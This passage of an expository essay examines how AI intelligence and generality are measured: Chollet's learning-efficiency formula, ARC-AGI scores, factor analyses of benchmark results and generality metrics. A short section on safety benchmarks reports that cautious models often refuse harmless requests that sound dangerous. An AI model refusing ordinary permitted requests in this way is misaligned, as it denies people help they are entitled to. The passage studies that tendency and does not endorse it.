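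Their case for specialization is more convincing as engineering advice. AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made dramatic progress by focusing on that problem. Training one system on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks share limited capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the same AI shouldn't handle both protein folding and laundry. But one learning method could produce both specialists, just as people with similar brains become surgeons and plumbers. A method that could do this for any useful task would be general in the sense of learning efficiency, and to that extent the proposal mostly renames the goal.

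The new definition also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose one system learns a new game in an hour and a new language in ten, while another takes ten hours to learn the game and one to learn the language. Which system adapts faster overall depends on how much games and languages count, just as the ranking of agents A and B depended on the reference machine. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks to those with utility, but leave others to define utility.

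Anyone comparing how fast people and programs learn would have to decide what "fast" means. Suppose a program masters a new board game in a day by playing ten million games against itself, while a person reaches the same standard after five years and ten thousand games. The program took less time, but the person needed only a thousandth as many games.

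## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, judges learners by how much experience they need, such as the number of games they play, rather than how long they take. He argues that skill at a task isn't proof of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like by training it on more data or building knowledge into it.

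A program can gain skill just by storing more data. For example, it could store the best move for millions of situations in a video game and, in a new situation, make the move stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations it would play superbly, but it would be no better at any other game. Built-in knowledge can have the same effect. If an engineer works out how to solve one type of IQ puzzle and writes the method into a program, the program will get full marks on those puzzles using only the engineer's intelligence.

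OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

A person's skill at chess is evidence of a broader ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and the same ability would have helped them learn many other skills. We can't infer this about a machine that became good at chess in some other way.

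### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that require it to adapt. His formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD/(P + E)]

where Σ means adding up the results for every course of training C that brings the learner to the required skill.

| Part | Meaning | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
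| Scope | Which tasks go into the average | No, someone has to choose them |
| ω | How much the task matters | No, someone has to choose it |
| θ | The skill the learner must reach | Yes |
| p(C) | The probability of that course of training | Roughly, by repeating the training |
| GD | Generalization difficulty: the share of the solution that the learner can't get from its starting knowledge or from the simplest program that fits the training | Not exactly |
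| P | Prior knowledge: the share of the solution the learner starts with | Not exactly |
| E | Experience: the useful new information in the training, relative to the length of the solution | Roughly, by counting examples or actions |

Generalization difficulty is zero if the simplest program that fits the training also passes the test. Suppose a learner is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails if −0.1 is also true. A learner that remembered both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get −0.1 right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future can require more than the simplest explanation of the past, whereas Legg and Hutter relied on Occam's razor.

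GD, P and E all depend on the length of the shortest possible program, so nobody can calculate them exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate universal intelligence. Chollet acknowledges that fully quantifying prior knowledge is impractical. He recommends comparing only learners with similar prior knowledge, to see which needs less experience to reach the same level of skill.

The scope is a matter of choice, and Chollet chooses tasks that matter to humans. He explicitly rejects ranking all minds on one universal scale and thinks two systems are comparable only on tasks that both can learn. Oldenburg and colleagues nevertheless group his work with attempts at such a ranking.

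### Ten examples and ten thousand

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 bits of it, so P is 0.2. They train on the same ten examples, each containing 40 bits of useful information. They must work out the remaining 400 bits themselves, so GD is 0.4.

The fast learner absorbs each example the first time, so E is 10 × 40/1,000, or 0.4. The slow learner has to go through the set 1,000 times, which makes 10,000 examples. If it learns at a steady pace, each example contains on average 20 bits that it hasn't yet absorbed, so E is 10,000 × 20/1,000, or 200. Both always reach the same skill, so we can set the other terms to 1:

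- Fast learner: 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.67
- Slow learner: 0.4/(0.2 + 200) = 0.002

The fast learner scores about 330 times as high. The ratio isn't 1,000, mainly because the formula counts useful information and not examples.

A third learner starts with 560 bits and needs only one example. Its P + E is 0.56 + 0.04, or 0.6, so it also scores 0.67. It needed a tenth as many examples as the fast learner only because it started with more knowledge. A program that starts with the whole solution has a GD of zero, so it scores zero however well it performs.

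### Grid puzzles and games without instructions

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new grid and must apply the rule, choosing the size of the answer and the colour of every cell. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but the original rules allowed three attempts. In one task, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. In another, the test-taker must find the shape that appears most often.

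The tasks use no words or pictures of real things. Solving them requires only ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and space that resemble infants' core knowledge. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each task, so every task is solvable, but an average person might not be able to solve them all.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version but is much harder for machines. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, for example, Vakde trained a small network from scratch, and it got only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. People can solve all the new tasks without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of the annual contest based on the tests.

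ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organization first tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, which is a slightly demanding standard because it leaves out anyone who didn't finish.

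An AI system's score depends on how far it gets and how many actions it needs. This is closer to Chollet's formula than the grid puzzles are, because each action is a small amount of experience. He had suggested a similar test in 2019, which would be scored by how much feedback a test-taker needed before it could reliably solve a task.

### How AI systems caught up

The best contest score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024 (ARC Prize, 2024). That December, OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75%. The Decoder describes a later system that scores above 40% for less than a cent per task.

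AI systems took less than two years to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%, at a cost ARC Prize estimates at 20 cents per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system won the next contest with 91.25% on the hidden tasks, and that three other teams passed 85%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists the computing budget for contest entries as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

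On ARC-AGI-3, leading models went from under 1% to nearly 100% within months. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gives the low figure for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Later scores depend heavily on the software around the model:

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
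| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard set-up, 81.2%. There, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's two runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, and the cheaper run scored higher. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar gain in score for an earlier model. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by embedding the model in a larger agent system.

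The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's view that general settings available to every customer are fair, but software made for the benchmark isn't. This is a sensible rule. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a model that can also do this is easier to compare with them. Software designed around these games would bring back the problem of skill that comes partly from the engineers' intelligence rather than the model's.

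With the provider's set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. By this measure, the best AI systems now learn unfamiliar games of this kind more efficiently than ordinary people do.

The comparison changes if we count energy instead of actions. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.07 cents' worth of electricity per game. Chollet's formula leaves out energy, time and computing power, though he says it might make sense to include them for some purposes.

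### Whether the puzzles favour people

Chollet deliberately chose core knowledge that favours people. If someone shuffled the cells of every grid in the same way before showing them to anyone, the grids would contain the same information, but people would find most of the tasks impossible because they could no longer see objects, lines or symmetry. A program with no built-in idea of neighbouring cells would do equally well with or without the shuffling.

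A different choice of tasks could favour machines. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest computer methods. People are also almost helpless with shapes in four dimensions.

A low ARC score can therefore mean either that the system learns inefficiently or that it lacks ideas that people bring to the test. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built core knowledge into a program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. So the right starting ideas help, but most of the difficulty is in combining them. Chollet also admits that nobody knows exactly which ideas are innate in people, or whether the puzzles capture them.

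### A slow learner that can do everything

Suppose a machine trained for a million years and can now do everything people can do, from surgery to writing novels. Chollet's formula gives it a low score if we count its experience from the start of training, because it needed so much. If we count from today, the score is zero, because the machine can already do every task and has nothing left to generalize to.

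It would be odd to call this machine unintelligent. Someone who needed 15 years to become an excellent surgeon isn't a worse surgeon than someone who needed ten. A defender of Chollet could reply that the machine might be helpless if a new disease appeared, which is a good reason to test it on new tasks. But if it copes well with them, its slow training no longer counts against it.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it, which is a reasonable middle position. Chollet wanted a goal that would steer researchers towards flexible systems, and he doesn't claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. Giving no credit for skills a system already has makes sense for that goal.

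### Evolution and pretraining

A newborn baby has inherited the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. An AI model that starts a new game has already learned from an enormous amount of text during pretraining. Any comparison of how efficiently they learn depends heavily on whether we count these histories as experience.

Chollet counts the knowledge we inherit from evolution as prior knowledge. He thinks there can't be very much of it, because evolution encodes information in genes slowly and only about stable features of the world. His formula includes only the knowledge present at birth, not the evolutionary history that produced it.

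We could treat pretraining in the same way, as the source of whatever relevant knowledge the finished model contains, or we could treat the untrained network as the learner and all the text as its experience. This choice can greatly change the result for the same learner. Suppose everything the slow learner in the earlier example absorbed is useful for a second task of the same size. If we start counting before its training, its 10,000 examples add 200 to the formula's denominator, but if we start afterwards, the 400 bits it retained add only 0.4.

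A fair comparison should start both learners at similar points. Comparing an adult with a pretrained model shows which learns a new task more efficiently now, and on ARC-AGI-3 the best models win. To find out which is better at learning from scratch, we would have to compare a baby with an untrained network. The nearest evidence comes from small networks that learn only from puzzles. One with 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal, far below the pretrained systems. But this isn't quite a fair test of the network, because the people who solve these puzzles have had years of experience with objects and space.

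A learner may also inherit better ways of learning. Chollet thinks these strategies are intelligence itself, so he doesn't correct for them as an advantage. By the same reasoning, if pretraining teaches a model how to learn, that part of its effect should count in the model's favour. He concedes that the line between knowledge and learning strategies is partly subjective, and nobody has a way to separate the two inside a large model.

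Part of the rise in scores on the first two versions of ARC came from practice on similar puzzles, although Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for. The 2025 winners made heavy use of artificially generated training data, and The Decoder reports that AI companies tune their systems to ARC's style of puzzle. Vakde argues that ARC is still far from solved as a test of learning from little data, if we exclude large language models and systems that rely on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

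The games are harder to practise for because the ones in the final test are hidden. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without training its network on the test games. The system tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records in files which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. It therefore learns within the game, although it depends on a large pretrained model.

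### Whether one family of puzzles can stand for all learning

Intelligence tests became respected partly because they predicted results outside the test, such as school grades. In 2019, Chollet acknowledged that nobody had shown this for ARC. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) found that models with higher scores on the first two versions of ARC weren't reliably better at practical tasks, such as answering questions, or preferred by the people who talked to them. This is evidence against using ARC to measure general usefulness, but weaker evidence against using it to measure learning, because a model can answer many practical questions from what it already knows.

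The contest's organizers point to AI's recent successes in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They think such work and ARC-AGI-3 both draw on the ability to find goals, plan, remember and explore. This is plausible, but models that improve at nearly everything will improve at both games and proofs even if the two have little in common. A better test would compare models with similar knowledge to see whether those that learn the games with fewer actions also learn other new skills from fewer examples.

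One reason to doubt this in people is that Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much someone learned on a verbal task and how much they learned on a spatial one. ARC's games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and a player can finish one in minutes, whereas learning a trade takes months, often with vague feedback and no single correct answer. ARC Prize doesn't regard success on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, and it plans to release a fourth version in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

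## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

ARC's puzzles and games are one small family of tasks. Other researchers have looked for a general ability in AI across many benchmarks. They collect the scores of many models and extract a common factor, the AI general factor, as psychologists extract g from a test battery. Nearly all these studies use large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text.

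Models are hard to compare, partly because most have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. The older models came out before the newer benchmarks existed, and developers no longer report scores on the older benchmarks. Krakauer's main analysis therefore covers only 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science).

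Benchmarks also become less useful once all the leading models get nearly full marks. The models' scores then hardly differ, so they can't correlate much with scores on other benchmarks.

Deciding what counts as a separate model is also hard, because anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and upload the result under a new name. If a sample contains 100 near-copies of a strong model and 100 near-copies of a weak one, any two benchmarks on which the strong model scores higher will correlate at almost 1, even though the sample effectively contains only two models.

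### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks, which ranged from summarizing news articles to solving mathematics problems. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.56. They concluded that the models' abilities were better described by three factors than by one: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together these accounted for 82% of the variance.

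The study had almost as many tasks as models, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, with a score of 0.70 on an index where 0.95 is the usual standard. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, produced much the same three factors.

The three factors correlated with one another at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22, which could mean that a general factor lies above them. Three correlations are too few to test this, but we can calculate how strongly each factor would load on a general factor. Comprehension would load at about 1, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.43, so the general factor would be nearly identical to the comprehension factor.

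Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a far larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They began with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The correlations among the 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. For humans, they report that the average correlation is typically 0.45–0.50 and that the general factor typically accounts for 40–50% of the variance.

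Part of this gap comes from AI benchmarks being more reliable than human tests. Some benchmarks have thousands of questions, and models don't get tired. The benchmarks had a median reliability of 0.97, compared with perhaps 0.75–0.80 for the parts of a human IQ test in practice. Spearman's correction for unreliability raises the models' average correlation only to 0.75 but raises the human average to about 0.61, which closes nearly half the gap.

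The tests were also less varied than those in a human intelligence test battery. Three tests of factual knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, and no test measured spatial ability, memory span or speed. Ilić and Gignac point out that even the verbal parts of the Wechsler tests, which are fairly similar to one another, correlate at only 0.55–0.60 in people.

Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit a general factor above four broad abilities from the CHC model, but this produced negative variances, which are impossible. The model they eventually accepted has a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. It also allows three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explain. They adjusted this model to suit the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

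They called their factor "artificial general ability" because they did not want to assume it was intelligence. It might instead be achievement, meaning knowledge and skill the models acquired in training. Gignac had argued elsewhere that the evidence favoured achievement, since a test of intelligence needs problems that are new to the test-taker. The 2024 study couldn't settle this, because it had no good test of fluid intelligence.

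### The passage of time

A sample of models that spans several years will have a general factor even if abilities are uncorrelated within each generation. Suppose one generation averages 40 on two benchmarks and the next averages 80 on both. Within each generation, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5, and the two benchmarks are uncorrelated. If we combine equal numbers of models from the two generations, the correlation between the benchmarks is 400/(400 + 25), or 0.94.

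Krakauer's sample spans several years. The average correlation between eight benchmarks was 0.82, and the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance in the core set of five. But release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of those five. If it accounted for 60% on every benchmark, and the scores were otherwise unrelated, each pair would correlate at 0.6, and the first component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 68%, of the variance.

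To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. All ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77% of the variance. A model that is good for its date at mathematics therefore tends to be good for its date at programming and science too. This is strong evidence that time isn't the whole explanation. But removing the trend doesn't remove differences in size and cost, which can be enormous even between models released in the same month.

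Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance, compared with 77% among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to developers starting to specialize. This may be right, but the samples are tiny. Better models also have less room to differ on the easier benchmarks, which lowers correlations, just as an easy test would among able children.

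The last group contains only four models. It starts in September 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell to 64%, and a large second component seemed to separate difficult reasoning from broad recall. However, scores from four models can't produce more than three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the second factor can't be confirmed statistically.

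He also removed the first component from the scores of the 19 models. Seven of the ten correlations between the leftover benchmark scores were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a hidden trade-off, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another, but removing the component itself makes the average negative. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five leftover scores must then add up to about zero, and if five equally variable quantities always add up to zero, their average correlation is −1/4.

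The pattern of the leftover correlations is more informative than their average because it hints at narrower abilities beneath the general factor, like those that Spearman's Latin and French papers revealed. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science at 0.59, and school mathematics with programming at 0.53.

### Larger samples and rival structures

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. It compared the scores with random data and found only one factor larger than chance would produce. That factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it at more than 0.76.

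They suspected that this unity came partly from benchmarks measuring much the same thing, so they gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The overall score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But an image-based version of Raven's matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher, but this result suggests that a more varied battery would have a weaker general factor.

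Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures:

| Structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction of held-out answers (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six factors with a general factor above them | 0.05 | 0.94 |
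| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor and six unrelated specific factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor and six correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues preferred the fifth structure, a bifactor model, in which each question draws directly on both the general factor and something specific to its benchmark. The model's advantage over the third structure is very small, so the comparison is better evidence for a general factor than for any particular arrangement beneath it.

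None of the structures fully explained how closely the questions were related. Many of the 4,000 entries were adjusted copies of a few base models, so the sample contained much less independent information than 4,000 unrelated models would have provided.

When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, about 90% of the public leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A single score of this kind can separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor way to choose the best of several strong models.

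### Safety benchmarks

It might seem that any set of benchmarks would produce one strong factor among AI models. Safety benchmarks show otherwise. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers to eight of them, which measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. Their factor analysis covered 134 models. One factor accounted for 47% of the variance but fitted badly, while three accounted for 77% and fitted well:

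- Refusal strictness is how readily a model turns down requests.
- Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- Contextual harm correlated with refusal strictness at 0.65.

Some of the correlations were negative, so there was no positive manifold. Two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests correlated at 0.89 with each other, but between −0.67 and −0.77 with a third that rewards answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. A cautious model does well on the first two and badly on the third.

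These benchmarks measure how models tend to behave more than what they can do, so the result doesn't count against a general factor of ability. But it does show that positive correlations among ability benchmarks are a real finding, because testing AI models doesn't always produce them. It also shows that a factor's percentage share can mislead, since 47% would look respectable for a human g factor, but a single factor describes these data badly.

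### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to give AI models a single score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

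A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should score σ(−0.8), or 31%, and GPT-5 should score σ(1.3), or 79%.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The results can be used to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link them. If model X beats model Y on an easy benchmark, and Y beats model Z on a hard one, the method can place all three on one scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible combinations.

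The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1, and the published index converts the results to more convenient numbers. Ratios between scores are meaningless, as they are for IQ, but unlike IQ, the index can show growth.

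Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models was rising by about 0.55 a year on the original scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In late 2025, the top ten models were within about 0.2 of one another, or a little over four months of progress at that rate.

Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully capture a model's capabilities, and that they assumed one for simplicity. To check whether the number is still useful, they compared it with time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, based on how long people need for the same task. Their capability score accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks gives a better summary than relying on one, though the score and time horizons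 both rise over time, which inflates their agreement.

The prediction errors show some specialization. Claude models did better than their capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a PCA of the same kind of data, limited to newer benchmarks and to models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness".

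### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

The AI general factor accounts for anything from half to 90% of the variance in these studies, but most of the differences come from how researchers measured it. Average correlations are easier to compare:

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Reported share | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors | 82% | 0.56 |
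| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor in a bifactor model | 66% | 0.73 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor | 75% | About 0.75 (implied) |
| Krakauer, all differences | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% | 0.88 (implied) |
| Krakauer, release date removed | 19 | 5 | PCA | 77% | 0.71 |

The average correlations behind Krakauer's 77% and Ilić and Gignac's 66% are nearly the same, despite the gap between the percentages. As with human tests, PCA gives larger shares than factor analysis, especially in small batteries. If Ilić and Gignac had used PCA, the first component would have accounted for at least (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or 75%, of the variance. By the same formula, the first component in Burnell and colleagues' data would have accounted for at least 58%, even though their main result was three factors.

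The strength of the general factor also depends on which benchmarks are included. A set made up mostly of mathematics and programming will have a stronger one than a set that also includes vision and long projects. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for economic benchmarks, but we can't conclude that economic abilities are more unified than the ones Epoch AI analysed.

The range of models also matters, since a sample with both very weak and very strong models will have higher correlations between benchmark scores. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which can change the result. To find out whether the factor is growing or shrinking, researchers would need to apply one method to the same benchmarks and to comparable groups of models.

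### What produces the factor

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as the factory's devices had a strong general factor because some had better parts throughout.

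AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models overtook specialized programs on many language tasks, even though they had learned only to predict text.

Shared training data is another possible explanation. Krakauer notes that large language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores correlate even without a shared mechanism. But data that every model has in common can't explain why some models do better than others. Those differences have to come from the amount or quality of the text each model learned from. A larger collection is likely to contain more law, medicine and computer code, so it could raise many separate skills together, much as in Thomson's sampling model.

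Model size has a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and Hardy and colleagues also found a strong link. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect benchmark scores. This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and no dominant factor remained.

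This resembles the size factor in Shalizi's data on cars. The AI general factor could still reflect a real ability, because a larger network may be better at finding patterns of every kind. If so, removing the effect of size also removes part of the ability researchers want to measure. The correlation of 0.54 also means that size accounts for only 29% of the variance in the factor.

The best evidence for separate abilities is that some training affects them differently. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). Hardy and colleagues found that some chat training was associated with better instruction-following but worse scores on a benchmark of less formal reasoning. Epoch AI considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because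 Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence.

A broad ability that grows with model size and better training, with narrower skills on top, fits the evidence better than either broad ability or narrow skills alone. Skills may also support one another, as in mutualism. For example, practice at programming might improve reasoning.

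Experiments could distinguish between these explanations better than more factor analysis could. Researchers could take identical copies of one model, train each copy further in a different skill, and test every copy on all the skills. Every copy would improve at all of them if the deep explanation is right, but mainly at the skill it had practised if the contingent explanation is right.

Epoch AI suggests a simpler test: finding a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training and checking whether it correlates with the first component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training contained. The answer matters most for tasks that no developer has prepared a model for, because a high general score is a good reason to expect success on them in a deep world but not in a contingent one.

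## Measuring how even one system's abilities are

A general factor summarizes how AI models differ from one another, so even a strong one doesn't show whether any particular model is a generalist. A model's score on the factor mostly reflects how high its results are, so a model that does moderately well at everything can get the same score as one that excels at half the tasks and fails the rest.

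Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a population with a strong general factor can still contain a few extreme specialists. If someone adds many copies of a program that solves only one kind of hard problem, the ordinary programs may look like outliers.

We could instead measure how much one agent's own scores vary across tasks, but this can also mislead us about which agent is more general unless we know how difficult the questions are. In one of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' examples, two agents take six tasks with four questions each, and both average 62.5%. The first agent's scores are more even, since it gets two or three questions right on every task while the second fails two tasks completely. But the second agent reliably answers easy questions and fails hard ones, whereas the first fails every question in one of the four subject areas, however easy.

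### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start with a curve that shows an agent's success rate ψ(h) on tasks of each difficulty h. They define capability as the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

To find how evenly the agent succeeds, they calculate a second area, which gives more weight to success on harder tasks:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

The spread is then

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

and generality is 1/S. Here are four agents with the same capability on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

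| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing beyond | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Success falls steadily from 100% at 0 to 0% at 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Solves half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves nothing up to 5 and everything beyond | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For the agent that solves half the tasks at every level, Ψ is 0.5 × 10, or 5, and M is 0.5 × 10²/2, or 25. The spread is √(50 − 25), which is 5.

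The formula is easier to understand if we imagine that an agent has a difficulty limit for each kind of task, always succeeding below it and always failing above it. Capability is then the average of these limits, and spread is their standard deviation. The agent that solves half of everything might have a limit of 10 on word problems and 0 on number problems, which gives it a capability of 5 and a spread of 5.

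Hernández-Orallo and colleagues convert spread into a normalized generality between −1 and 1 so that they can compare tests with different difficulty scales. The first agent in the table scores 1, the agent that solves half of everything scores 0, and the last agent scores −1.

These measures work for a single agent, so each of the thousand clones would have a capability and a generality. They also require a different kind of test. Psychologists usually leave out questions that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong, because those questions don't show differences between people. But a test of generality needs very easy questions, since failing them distinguishes a specialist from a generalist of modest ability.

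High generality also makes an agent more predictable. A perfectly general agent that solves one task will solve every easier one, but when an agent with low generality solves a task, we learn little about how it will do on the next.

### Mazes, letter series and scents

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes and asked them to find a route through each that collected as many yellow dots as possible. Difficulty depended on features such as the size of the maze and the number of steps. Normalized generality averaged 0.31, and about 13% of people scored below zero, meaning they did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. Some people were very general even though the general factor in the group was weak, with no single factor explaining more than 12.3% of the variance in the results. With only 23 mazes, though, a few careless mistakes could change a person's generality score considerably.

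They also reanalysed results from the C-test's letter series for 48 people and added 12 programs. The people averaged 0.45. Two programs that look for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. These programs solved some difficult series with that kind of pattern but failed simple series with other patterns. A program not designed for letter series was close to the human average on both measures.

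Machines aren't always less general, however. On another test, people and simple learning programs had similar capability, but the programs were more general.

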